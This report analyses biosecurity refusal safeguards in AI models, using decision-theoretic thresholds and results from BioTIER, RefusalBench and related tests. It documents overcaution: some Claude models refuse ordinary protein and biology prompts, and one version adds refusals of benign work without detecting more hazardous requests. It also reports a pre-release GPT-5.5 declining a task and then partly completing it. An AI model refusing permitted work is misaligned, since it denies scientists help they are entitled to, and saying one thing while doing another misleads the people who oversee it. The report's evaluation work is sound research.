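When misuse is rare, a block is very weak evidence against the person who made the request. If a company suspended everyone its filter flagged, almost all of them would be innocent. Rarity alone does not change a biologist's risk of being wrongly blocked, which is still 5% for an average request.

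False positives, like restricted knowledge, may be concentrated in a few fields. If all 49,995 were in fields that make up a tenth of the requests, those fields would lose half of their requests.

### When the stakes are unequal

So far the calculation treats all errors alike, but helping someone start an epidemic is far worse than delaying an experiment. Decision theory gives a simple rule for such cases. Let p be the probability that a request is misuse, b the loss from blocking a benign request, and m the loss from aiding a harmful one. Answering the request has an expected loss of p × m, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × b. Blocking is better when

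p × m > (1 − p) × b, which is the same as p > b / (b + m).

If the two losses are equal, the developer should block only requests that are more likely than not to be misuse. If m is a million times b, it should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being misuse. Because m is an average over all harmful requests, most of which would come to nothing, it can be that large only if some of them could end in an enormous catastrophe.

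In the example with 100 hazardous requests in 1,000,000, the average request has a one in 10,000 chance of being misuse. That is a hundred times the threshold, so a developer with no classifier should block every biology request. A classifier would let the developer clear some requests, but only those where the evidence makes misuse at least a hundred times less likely than average. A developer that accepted these stakes and did not yet trust its classifier would do roughly what Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all of biology blocked.

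Perfect calibration does not solve the problem. A detector is calibrated if its probabilities are accurate, so that among requests it gives a one in 100,000 chance of misuse, one in 100,000 is misuse. Those requests are ten times over the threshold, so under the rule the developer blocks them all, turning away 99,999 benign requests for each harmful one. This happens even with accurate probabilities because the available information cannot separate the requests any further.

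If the bell curves for hazardous and benign requests are three standard deviations apart and the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the rule blocks 99.9% of hazardous requests but also 51% of benign ones. At four standard deviations, it still blocks 20% of benign requests.

These results depend heavily on the ratio of m to b. With the three-deviation detector and m only 10,000 times b, the rule blocks 7% of benign requests and catches 93% of hazardous ones. This setting also has the highest J, so maximising J is right only if the ratio of the losses matches the rarity of misuse. If m is 1,000 times b, the rule blocks 1.2% of benign requests and catches 77% of hazardous ones. Two developers with the same detector could therefore reasonably block 1% or 51% of benign biology requests, depending on how bad they think misuse would be.

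Both losses are very uncertain, and b includes any delay to new treatments. One way to avoid assigning them values is to limit the rate of intervention on legitimate questions. Mahato sets this limit in advance, looks for a threshold that meets it, and reports failure if none does. The limit is easier to audit than an estimate of m, but whoever sets it must still judge how much safety a lost answer is worth.

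Developers can also change the other quantities in the rule. Verifying that a user is a scientist can lower p for that user. Falling back to a weaker model lowers b, because the user still gets some answer, so the rule justifies sending more requests to the fallback than developers would refuse outright.

### When a block does not prevent the harm

The rule is correct only if blocking a harmful request prevents the whole loss m. Blocking often prevents less, because the person can look elsewhere or may lack the skill to use the answer. If blocking prevents a share r of the expected harm, its benefit is r × m, and the threshold becomes b / (b + r × m).

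If blocking prevents only 1% of the harm, the effective ratio falls from a million to 10,000, and the threshold rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. The three-deviation detector then blocks 7% of benign requests instead of 51%. If blocking prevents no harm, the threshold is 1 and no block is worthwhile. A dispute about r can therefore change the right policy as much as a large improvement in the detector would.

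Knight and colleagues' results suggest one reason why r may be low. They calculated a risk score of 89 for someone who could use all 26 models and always got the most harmful answer available, compared with 14 for the most cautious model alone. That gap is a rough guide at best, since the score measures the content of answers, not what anyone could do with them. The gap would also matter much less if the cautious model were far more capable than the others, because weaker models could not replace the help it withheld.

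Alternatives also help benign users. A biologist who can get the same answer from another company loses little when one service refuses, so b falls along with r × m. If both fall by the same proportion, the threshold stays the same. Otherwise, it rises or falls depending on whether attackers or scientists can switch more easily.

The value of r for one company also depends on what its competitors do. Marshall and colleagues use the term "safeguard arbitrage" for exploiting differences between models' safeguards, and they propose a minimum standard that all leading developers could adopt. A company acting alone might correctly conclude that its own block prevents little harm and hinders its users somewhat. If every company reasoned that way, none would block, even if all would prefer a common standard that prevented much more of the harm.

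## BioTIER: testing refusal and helpfulness in the same models

BioTIER covers only biology, whereas general tests of over-refusal contain little of it. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, designed BioTIER to test the same models on questions they should refuse and questions they should answer. It therefore gives fairly direct evidence of how much usefulness the strictest models lose.

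### Three sets of prompts

Marshall and colleagues divided 542 prompts into three sets, according to who should get an answer:

| Set | Prompts | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Narrow subjects with the greatest potential for mass harm | Nobody, apart from specially vetted people who test safeguards |
| Dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work |
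| Related biology | 144 | Ordinary biology and close-to-boundary content | Everyone |

They also recommend that developers leave the material in the catastrophe set out of training data altogether.

The dual-use set covers a good deal of normal laboratory work, such as measuring how much of a pathogen a sample contains, creating animal models of severe human diseases and writing biosafety documents. A separate label marks prompts about pathogens and toxins that governments regulate, so that a provider could block those prompts even for verified scientists.

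The related biology set, or "benign set" in this section, covers 24 subjects with six prompts each. Fourteen of the subjects are ordinary fields such as immunology and protein engineering. The other ten supply the close-to-boundary content, which consists of harmless questions about subjects close to hazardous ones. One of these questions is how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection.

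Fifteen specialists with doctorates and expertise in fields such as virology and biosecurity wrote every prompt by hand. Reviewers checked each prompt in three rounds and kept only those they agreed on. Marshall and colleagues then used language models to look for gaps in coverage, and the specialists wrote more prompts to fill them. The prompts vary in tone, length and directness, so a model can't do well just by reacting to alarming words. SecureBio also uses the two restricted sets to help decide what to withhold from its own publications.

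### How a response is scored

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 language models from ten developers between April and June 2026. They put each prompt to each model ten times, as a single question with no follow-up and no tools, which comes to about 280,000 responses. They scored each response as follows:

1. If the company's service reported that it had blocked the request, the response counted as a refusal.
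2. Otherwise, three smaller language models (one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) read the response and voted on whether it contained the substance of what the prompt had asked for.
3. An empty response counted as a refusal, unless the model's reasoning was available, in which case they scored the reasoning instead.

The jury of three models judges a response by its content rather than its phrasing. A substantive answer with warnings counts as an answer, while a friendly response that offers only generalities counts as a refusal. This rule is sensible because a model's stated refusal can be misleading. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on longer tasks, the model sometimes declined a task and then completed part of it. However, the rule may give a weak model credit for refusing when it lacks the knowledge to give a specific answer. All three jurors agreed on about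 96% of the responses they read.

The scores measure a company's whole service, including any filters the company runs alongside the model. The pre-release GPT-5.5 answered benign prompts about as often as GPT-5.4 but refused fewer hazardous ones. SecureBio drew no conclusion about how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse once released, because OpenAI had switched off its filters for the GPT-5.5 test, while GPT-5.4 was scored with them on.

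### What the 52 models did

The two restricted sets together contain 398 prompts that a model should refuse when an ordinary user asks. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of them, the lowest share, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%, the highest. Scores on the 144 benign prompts varied much less, and most models answered more than 98% of them.

Anthropic's models had the highest refusal rates and the most over-refusal. Eight Claude models refused more than 90% of the restricted prompts. Sonnet 4.6, the strictest, answered only 76.3% of the benign ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 95.5% of the restricted prompts and answered 78.7% of the benign ones. The other six answered between 86.3% and 89.4% of the benign prompts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1% of the restricted prompts, which Marshall and colleagues attribute to Anthropic's policy of reserving its strongest protections for its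 most capable models.

The full-size models in OpenAI's GPT-5 generation and the reasoning models in xAI's Grok family mostly refused between 65% and 80% of the restricted prompts, and they answered nearly all the benign ones. No model with downloadable weights refused half of the restricted prompts. Of these models, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most, at 47.1%.

Newer generations of models often refused far more restricted prompts than their predecessors. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused roughly 9–12% of these prompts, while its Gemini 3 models refused about 45–54%. Both series answered at least 98% of the benign prompts, so Google clearly had room to make its models safer without making them much less helpful to ordinary users. Anthropic had much less room, because its models already refused nearly everything in the restricted sets.

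### Which models do well on both counts

Each model's J is the share of restricted prompts it refused minus the share of benign prompts it refused. Most of the benign scores below are ranges that cover a group of similar models, so most J values are ranges too.

| Model | Restricted prompts refused | Benign prompts answered | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86–89% | 0.81–0.84 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95–98% | 0.76–0.78 |
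| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 77.3% | 98–100% | 0.75–0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | 98–100% | 0.71–0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (May) | 45.5% | 98–100% | 0.44–0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98–100% | 0.04–0.06 |

Grok 4.20 also had the highest J, 0.787, in a separate test by Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*.

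GPT-5 clearly dominates the smaller GPT-5 nano, which refused fewer of the restricted prompts (59.6%) and answered fewer of the benign ones. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning narrowly dominates OpenAI's o3-pro. No model in the table strictly dominates DeepSeek-V3.1, but GPT-5 comes very close, since it refused 68 percentage points more of the restricted prompts and answered at most about two points fewer of the benign ones.

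Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many restricted prompts as the two stricter Claude models and answered more of the benign ones. Compared with Opus 4.7, it refused 0.6 percentage points fewer restricted prompts (about two of 398) and answered 8 to 11 points more of the benign ones. A company that randomly sent 40% of requests to Sonnet 4.6 and 60% to Opus 4.8 would refuse the same share of restricted prompts as Opus 4.7 but answer more of the benign ones (82–84%).

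Whether Sonnet 4.6 is worse than Opus 4.8 depends on how much worse it is to aid a hazardous request than to block a benign one. If the benchmark scores carried over to the earlier example of 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them hazardous, Sonnet 4.6 would block one or two more hazardous requests than Opus 4.8, along with 100,000 to 131,000 more benign ones. That would be worthwhile only if aiding a hazardous request were at least 67,000 to 87,000 times as bad as blocking a benign one. A developer who put the ratio at a million would choose Sonnet 4.6 despite its lower J. Real requests are probably further from the boundary than BioTIER's benign prompts, so Sonnet 4.6 would make fewer extra refusals than this estimate, and the case for it would be somewhat stronger.

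### How the scores changed by July

On 2 July 2026 Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four of the models, with the same prompts and scoring. Only Opus 4.8 had stayed the same. The other three had changed a lot within about seven weeks:

| Model | Restricted prompts refused in May | In July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
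| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

All four models' scores on the benign prompts stayed within about two percentage points of their May values. Gemini 3.1 Pro's J therefore rose from about 0.45 to about 0.72.

A provider-side filter seems to have caused the change in Gemini. None of its refusals came from Google's service in May, but nearly all of them did by July. The changes in all three models affected many subjects at once, so they look like general policy changes rather than repairs to particular gaps.

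A model's name therefore does not fully identify what a benchmark has tested. A company can change its filter without releasing a new model, and a ranking can be out of date within weeks. Marshall and colleagues ran their original tests over almost three months, so some differences between models may reflect when each was tested.

SecureBio set up a public refusal tracker for this reason, and also includes safeguard results in a wider dashboard of AI capabilities in biology. It has since tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group of organisations in late June. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones, for a J of 0.65. That is close to GPT-5.5's position in May. The 52 models do not include Claude Fable 5, whose biology filter Anthropic loosened in August.

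### Why the trade-off may be bounded

Marshall and colleagues conclude that there is a "bounded tradeoff" among the strictest models. Most of those models still answered more than 85% of the benign prompts, and their wrong refusals tended to involve content close to the line between dangerous and benign knowledge. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* adds that defining that line better could probably resolve the problem. Marshall and colleagues also cite Gemini 3.1 Pro as evidence that a company can increase safety without reducing usefulness.

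The Gemini result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a lenient filter can be tightened to catch many more hazardous requests while blocking few additional benign ones. In the bell-curve model from the previous section, with hazardous and benign requests three standard deviations apart, a filter that catches 45.5% of hazardous requests blocks about 0.1% of benign ones. If the developer lowers the threshold until the filter catches 73.5%, it blocks 0.9% of benign requests, which is only about one more refusal in a set of 144 prompts. But catching 95% would mean blocking 9%. Google added a new filter and may well have improved its detector, but lowering a threshold could have produced much the same scores. The result doesn't show that Google could match Claude's refusal rate without losing as much helpfulness as Claude did.

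The same statistical model allows a rough comparison between companies. Opus 4.8's scores correspond to a distance of 2.7 to 2.9 standard deviations between the two groups of prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol's to about 2.7. If that is right, Anthropic and OpenAI had detectors of similar quality. The difference in how many restricted prompts they refused, 95% for one and 66% for the other, would then come mainly from their choice of threshold. Opus 4.7's scores correspond to a distance of only 2.5, so Anthropic's improvement between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 probably came from better detection. These distances are approximate, especially for models that answered almost every benign prompt, because one or two refusals change their estimates a lot.

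The individual refusals also suggest that models differ mainly in their thresholds for refusing. Strict models refused most of the prompts that lenient models refused, and others as well, as one would expect if the models ranked the prompts similarly but had different thresholds. The Grok models were a partial exception. In a statistical analysis of all the refusals, the overall tendency to refuse accounted for 61% of the variation between models.

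A further 10% reflected what kind of question a model refused. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. The benign prompts are generally more conceptual than the restricted ones, so this tendency probably made Anthropic's models refuse more benign prompts. Anthropic could reduce these refusals by concentrating on requests for practical detail, but this has its own risk. When SecureBio's specialists questioned the pre-release GPT-5.5, they found that it generally answered conceptual questions and refused practical ones. They thought this would probably limit the help available to novices, but that high-level advice might still be valuable to an experienced attacker.

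### Where the wrong refusals fall

Marshall and colleagues list the benign prompts that the two most over-cautious models refused in at least seven of ten attempts. Separating the close-to-boundary prompts from the ordinary ones gives these rates:

| Model | Close-to-boundary prompts refused | Ordinary biology prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 of 60 (38%) | 10 of 84 (12%) |
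| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 of 60 (35%) | 7 of 84 (8%) |

Wrong refusals cluster near the boundary, as Marshall and colleagues found. But a model that refuses one in eight or one in twelve questions about ordinary biology also has a noticeable problem away from it. Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused three of the six prompts on protein engineering.

The refusals near the boundary also affect important subjects. Sonnet 4.6 refused five of the six prompts on how pathogens evolve, a subject that includes the gradual changes that make influenza vaccines go out of date. It also refused half of the prompts on biosafety and biosecurity policy. By BioTIER's definition, everyone should get answers to all these prompts. Six prompts are too few to estimate a refusal rate for any one field, but the pattern fits the earlier concern about fields next to the hazard.

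A clearer definition of the boundary would help when a model misjudges what a question is about, but it would help less when a developer deliberately makes the model refuse neighbouring questions as a safety margin. Some of the loss was avoidable, since Opus 4.8 answered many more benign prompts than Opus 4.7 and refused almost as many restricted ones. It still refused more than one in ten benign prompts.

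### How demanding the benign prompts are

Most models scored so close to 100% on the benign set that it barely distinguishes between them; the difference between 98% and 100% is three prompts. The benign prompts are also generally shorter and less inventive than the restricted ones, so a model might tell the two groups apart partly by style. Some benign prompts are demanding, including one from a researcher whose experiment has yielded no DNA despite several changes to the procedure, but many ask for textbook explanations.

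A model that scores high on such questions may still refuse to help with longer research work. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents refused between 7% and 74% of routine biology tasks, depending on the system.

The yes-or-no scoring also hides differences in quality. A benign response counts as useful if it contains the substance requested, even if it is incomplete or partly wrong. A fallback to a weaker model would presumably count as an answer too. Answers to the restricted prompts may be too inaccurate to help anyone, so Marshall and colleagues describe their refusal scores as a limit on how much information a user could obtain, not a measure of uplift. One model's refusal also doesn't keep the information from a determined user, since only 10 of the 398 restricted prompts were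 consistently refused by all 52 models.

The test also covers only single questions in English, without deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. Longer conversations could change both scores, because a scientist who is refused at first might get an answer by explaining a legitimate purpose, and someone with bad intentions might get one by making up a purpose.

### Who decides what counts as correct

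The scores also depend on the specialists' judgement of which prompts are hazardous. One restricted subject, which Marshall and colleagues anonymised for safety, accounted for 42–45% of the prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. Marshall and colleagues may well be right to call this a blind spot, but developers might also have considered the subject and judged it less dangerous than the specialists did. Refusal rates alone don't show which explanation is correct.

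Outside biologists can't easily check the labels, because SecureBio gives the full set of prompts only to AI developers and vetted biosecurity researchers. Publishing the prompts would be risky and would make it easier for developers to train their models on the test. SecureBio keeps some prompts in reserve to detect such training.

Marshall and colleagues developed the taxonomy with several organisations that work on catastrophic risks, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND. Sentinel Bio, Coefficient Giving and several AI companies helped fund BioTIER's development. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* (2025) records a separate grant of $18,550 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for a public dashboard of test results.

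Marshall and colleagues state that the funders had no part in the taxonomy, prompts, analysis or writing, and did not review the paper before submission. There is no sign that the funding affected the results, which reflect poorly on companies with very different policies. A greater concern may be that it was largely specialists in catastrophic risk who decided which knowledge to restrict. Working virologists who depend on the dual-use material might have decided differently.

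### The loss that the usefulness score leaves out

The most serious problem with calling the trade-off bounded is how BioTIER scores its 149 dual-use prompts. Marshall and colleagues say verified scientists should get answers to these prompts, but they tested every model as an ordinary user would encounter it, so they counted each refusal as correct. These refusals raise a model's safety score without lowering its usefulness score.

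A verified scientist should get answers to 293 of the 542 prompts, of which 149 are dual-use and 144 are benign. Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 146 of the dual-use prompts and 33 of the benign ones. That leaves 114 answers, or 39% of what the scientist should receive, although the model's usefulness score is 76.3%. Opus 4.8 refused 145 of the dual-use prompts and would answer about 45% of the 293.

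J changes just as much. If the dual-use prompts count as legitimate requests, Sonnet 4.6's J falls from 0.73 to about 0.35, and Opus 4.8's from over 0.8 to about 0.37. The size of the trade-off therefore depends on who is asking. For an ordinary user, the strictest models withhold between a tenth and a quarter of the benign answers. A virologist without trusted access loses more than half of the answers that Marshall and colleagues think a verified scientist should have.

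The refusal score can't show whether a company has solved this problem. A perfect service for verified scientists would refuse all 249 catastrophe prompts and answer everything else, but that means refusing only 63% of the restricted prompts, so it would appear less safe than GPT-5. Some of GPT-5.5's drop from 67.2% to 52.3% could likewise come from dual-use answers that legitimate researchers wanted. Marshall and colleagues found that the changes affected both restricted sets, so some of the drop was probably a real loss of safety. Reporting separate scores for the catastrophe and dual-use sets, and repeating the test through a trusted-access account, would show how much.

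## Matched prompts: can a system tell benign from dual-use requests?

A model can do well on a refusal test without judging danger. Suppose every hazardous prompt in a test asks for a laboratory procedure and every benign one asks for a textbook explanation. A filter that blocked all requests for procedures would have a perfect J of 1, but it would also block every experimental biologist's request for a routine procedure. BioTIER has a milder form of this problem, since its benign prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than its restricted ones.

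Matched prompts largely remove this shortcut. The test's designers write a benign prompt and a risky one that share a task and style and differ only in the feature that should decide whether the model answers. If a model consistently answers one and refuses the other, it is probably responding to that feature.

### Three versions of the same request

Weidener and colleagues built RefusalBench this way and ran it on 19 models in May 2026. The benchmark has 141 prompts in 47 bundles of three, all about research on proteins, such as predicting a protein's structure or designing an enzyme. The prompts in a bundle describe the same task with different targets. The benign version concerns a well-studied protein with no regulatory restrictions, often a human one. The dual-use version concerns a target that governments control or that laboratories handle under high containment, and a borderline version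 falls between the two.

Prompt lengths did not differ significantly between the three tiers, and every technical keyword appeared in at least two of them. Each model received each prompt five times. A panel of language models rated the responses on a five-step scale from full compliance through partial answers to outright refusal.

A separate set of 15 prompts checks whether a model refuses anything at all. These prompts request practical help in making something more harmful and mention no medical or defensive purpose. The dual-use prompts in the main test have a legitimate research context, so it isn't obvious that a model should refuse them. Someone designing a drug against a dangerous pathogen could send much the same request. A high refusal rate on the dual-use prompts shows that a system detects a sensitive target, but not necessarily that it makes the right decision.

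Matching also introduces a shortcut, because only the target changes. A filter that checked each name against a list of controlled agents could score very well but would miss any threat not on the list.

### Refusing often and refusing well

Overall refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. In the table, J compares the dual-use tier with the benign one:

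| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.677 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
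| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

Kimi refused nearly every prompt and Llama refused almost none, but both have J values close to zero because neither distinguished much between the tiers. Grok 4.20 had the highest J of the 19 models but ranked only seventh in overall refusal rate.

However, Grok's lead over Sonnet 4.6 is uncertain. With 47 prompts in each tier, the margin of error on J is roughly 0.12 for Grok and 0.13 for Sonnet, and both are larger than the gap between the two models' scores. (Asking each prompt five times shows how consistent a model is but does not add new prompts.) Grok also let through almost a fifth of the dual-use prompts, so a developer who feared misuse enough could still prefer Sonnet. LatchBio, the company behind a test of AI agents called BioSecBench-Refusal, later found no erroneous refusals by the newer Grok 4.6 on the benign tasks in LatchBio's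 biology benchmarks. This supports the view that Grok's safeguards do little to hinder biologists.

The strict models look far less useful to protein researchers here than they did in BioTIER. Opus 4.7 answered 78.7% of BioTIER's benign prompts but refused 76.6% of RefusalBench's. OpenAI's full-size GPT-5 models answered nearly all of BioTIER's benign prompts, whereas GPT-5.5 refused more than half of RefusalBench's, a slightly higher share than it refused of the borderline ones. Many of BioTIER's benign prompts are textbook questions, while RefusalBench consists of specialist tasks. Refusals that only modestly limit a model's usefulness across biology can therefore limit it severely for people who engineer proteins.

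Refusals depended on the type of task as well as the target. On the benign tier, the four Claude models refused 10% of prompts about predicting a protein's structure, 84% of those about designing enzymes and all of those about making a protein more stable. Weidener and colleagues had ranked the task types beforehand by how directly someone could use the output, and the refusals broadly followed that ranking. They interpreted this as a policy of restricting practical help more than explanation, though they could not rule out that the models were reacting to particular words. Either way, the models accepted a protein in one request and refused it in another, so they were not deciding by the protein's name alone.

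### A stricter model that detected no more

RefusalBench also compares three successive versions of Claude Opus on the same prompts. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had usually refused. Its J was 65% lower than Opus 4.5's 0.671.

Adding refusals without dropping any is what one would expect from a lower threshold for refusing, not from better detection of dual-use requests. The comparison can't show that the change was worthless, because all three versions refused every dual-use prompt, which left no room for improvement. Opus 4.7 might have done better against disguised requests, which RefusalBench does not include. The comparison does show a large loss for legitimate users and no gain on undisguised requests.

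Opus 4.8 refuses 57% of the benign prompts on the public leaderboard that Weidener and colleagues maintain, compared with 77% for Opus 4.7 and 33% for Opus 4.6. The comparison is approximate because two of the three judges had changed by the time Opus 4.8 was scored.

### The choice of dangerous prompts

J depends on which prompts count as dangerous. If the 15 clearly harmful prompts replace the dual-use tier, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rises from 0.132 to 0.922, because the model refused 96% of the harmful prompts and only 3.8% of the benign ones. The leaderboard uses this version of J and places Gemini third.

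Both figures describe Gemini accurately, because it recognised blatant requests but let most dual-use research requests through. Whether that is a failure depends on whether anonymous users should get help with dual-use research, a policy question that cannot be settled with either version of J. A developer who wanted only to stop blatant requests would consider Gemini close to ideal, while one who followed BioTIER's tiers would consider it lax.

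Eight of the 19 models refused at least 95% of the clearly harmful prompts, and their refusal rates on benign prompts ranged from 3% to 91.5%. A model can evidently refuse blatantly harmful requests without refusing much ordinary protein research. This supports the optimistic view that much of the current loss of scientific usefulness is avoidable, at least when a request's purpose is clear from its text.

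### Answers that hedge but help

A yes-or-no score has to count every partial answer as either a refusal or compliance. Nine of the 18 leading models (Llama served as a comparison) refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave partial answers to at least a tenth of them. These answers typically left something out or added warnings but still gave some of the help requested.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers most often. It answered 16% of the dual-use prompts in full and 64% in part. If partial answers counted as refusals, its refusal rate on that tier would rise from 17% to 81%, about the same as Grok's. Its J would probably change less, because partial answers to benign prompts would have to count as refusals too. Across all the models, about 18% of responses to benign prompts were partial answers and another 20% were refusals, so the headline figures leave out some of the lost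 usefulness.

Whether a partial answer is a good compromise depends on what it contains. Weidener and colleagues note that it could be a complete procedure with a disclaimer or just a pointer to harmless background. About a third of the partial answers from the nine models cited a safety concern, but an answer can cite one and still include the hazardous information.

### Which layer earns the credit?

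A refusal may come from the model, the provider's filter or a filter added by a software developer. RefusalBench measures all three together. Of the 2,223 refusals by Claude models, 2,218 had a safety policy as the stated reason, which suggests that one provider-side filter produced most of them. Most refusals in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) also came from the provider's service, and refusals of routine and hazardous tasks rose and fell together.

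Changing the instructions given to the model had little effect on Claude's refusals overall. In a smaller follow-up, Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on benign prompts rose from 42% to 62% when the instructions described the user as a credentialed researcher. Such a description is poor evidence of credentials because anyone can write one. Matched prompts vary only the target, so they can't test how well a system would use real-world context. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) considers that context necessary for judging dual-use requests.

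Mahato set out to separate the layers of the "access path", meaning the model, the provider's safeguards and any filter applied afterwards. The study evaluates this path as a whole. The last layer, called a downstream filter here, can refuse a request, edit the answer or attach a warning, all of which count as restricting the response.

Let P be the share of prompts that the provider blocks, and F the share that pass the provider and are then restricted by the downstream filter. With d for dual-use prompts and b for benign ones, total selectivity is

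J = (P_d + F_d) − (P_b + F_b) = (P_d − P_b) + (F_d − F_b).

The first bracket on the right is the provider's selectivity, and the second is what the downstream filter adds. The second is negative if the filter mostly restricts benign prompts.

Mahato applied this to Claude Opus 4.5 on the 47 benign and 47 dual-use prompts from RefusalBench. The provider blocked all 47 dual-use prompts and 21 of the benign ones, so its selectivity was 26/47, or 55.3 percentage points. Adding a filter based on fixed rules about wording and format changed nothing. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro as a moderator restricted two more benign prompts, which lowered selectivity to 24/47, or 51.1 points. In both cases, the moderator had returned output in the wrong format, which the study's rules counted as a restriction.

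Both combinations had passed Mahato's preregistered test. Anyone who saw only the final results would have concluded that two downstream filters worked, when the provider had done all the useful filtering.

The calculation credits safeguards in the order they act, so it does not show that the downstream filters were useless. No dual-use prompt reached them, but they might have caught some on a path where the provider blocked nothing.

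In Mahato's earlier, exploratory study, Gemini 3.5 Flash's provider blocked none of the matched prompts, and adding a small Claude model as moderator produced a selectivity of 59.6 points. The moderator restricted only 3.3% of a separate set of legitimate questions. This suggests that a downstream filter can distinguish the tiers fairly well. But the same moderator failed in the registered test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 71.5% of the moderator's outputs were in the wrong format, so the result is still unconfirmed.

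Sonnet 4.6's results also changed within months, as other models' did on BioTIER. Weidener and colleagues found in May that Sonnet 4.6 refused about a third of the benign prompts. When Mahato sent it the same prompts that summer, the provider blocked 27 of 47 (57%). The filter may have changed, but Mahato also used different instructions and a different cloud service, either of which could explain the difference.

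### LAB-Bench as a measure of usefulness

A safeguard test also needs to measure what legitimate users lose. Mahato used LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks such as finding information in papers, reading figures, working with DNA sequences and troubleshooting failed laboratory protocols.

The registered test used LAB-Bench to check whether the downstream filter spoiled good answers, by comparing the share of correct answers with and without it. The test also measured how often the whole access path restricted a legitimate LAB-Bench task. Mahato set each filter's threshold on 106 tasks, requiring statistical confidence that the path would restrict no more than 20% of legitimate tasks, and then checked the result on another 107.

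The Opus path with the rule-based filter restricted none of those 107 LAB-Bench tasks, and the path with the Gemini moderator restricted 3.7%. Accuracy did not change with either. But the same two paths restricted 45% and 49% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench. A developer who tested only on LAB-Bench would have concluded that the safeguards barely hinder scientific work.

This is probably the clearest demonstration of why the benign prompts should resemble the risky ones. LAB-Bench is useful for testing whether a safeguard interferes with general research skills, but it provides little evidence about how the safeguard affects people whose work is close to the boundary between benign and dual-use research.

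The multiple-choice format is another weakness. A filter can remove the explanation and all the practical detail from an answer but leave the correct option, so accuracy can stay the same while the answer becomes much less useful.

The questions have also become easy for leading models. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports near-perfect or better-than-human results on parts of the original benchmark. The new version has more than 1,900 tasks, many of which require the model to write an answer or find the source itself. Accuracy on it was 26% to 46% lower, depending on the model. A safeguard that sent users to a weaker model might not lower scores on the old test but could well lower them on the new one.

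### The follow-up on BioCalibrate

Mahato next tested the two passing combinations on unseen prompts. Kumar's *BioCalibrate*, the source of these prompts, describes 169 pairs, each with an adversarial query and a benign one on the same topic. Mahato used the 104 pairs labelled as needing a refusal for the adversarial query and an answer for the benign one.

| Safeguards on Claude Opus 4.5 | Adversarial queries restricted | Benign queries restricted | Selectivity, in points |
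|---|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | 92 of 104 | 31 of 104 | 58.7 |
| Provider and rule-based filter | 95 of 104 | 31 of 104 | 61.5 |
| Provider and Gemini moderator | 92 of 104 | 42 of 104 | 48.1 |

Selectivity remained clearly positive on the new prompts, so the earlier result was not specific to RefusalBench. But both combinations exceeded the 20% limit on blocked benign queries, because the provider alone had already blocked 29.8%. This time 12 adversarial queries got past the provider. The rule-based filter caught three of them and the Gemini moderator caught none.

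BioCalibrate provides only weak support for precise claims. Kumar, an independent researcher, developed it during a three-day hackathon in April 2026. Most of the pairs came from 30 handwritten queries. One language model generated variants of these queries, a second accepted 142 of the 176 it checked, and Kumar added 27 handwritten pairs. No independent experts have confirmed the labels.

Variants of the same query also tend to produce similar results, so the 104 pairs contain less information than 104 independent pairs would. Mahato could not correct for this because the published data do not show which variants came from which original.

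Kumar's results also raise a question about the labels. Among eight models, most of them with downloadable weights, the best refused only 28% of the queries in the highest-risk category, where Kumar expected 100%. The models may have failed seriously, or some of the labels may be too strict, since Kumar describes the queries as textbook-level and drawn from published sources. Kumar also found that refusals followed a pathogen's notoriety more than its estimated risk. This may be an example of the name shortcut, but no expert panel has checked the risk estimates either.

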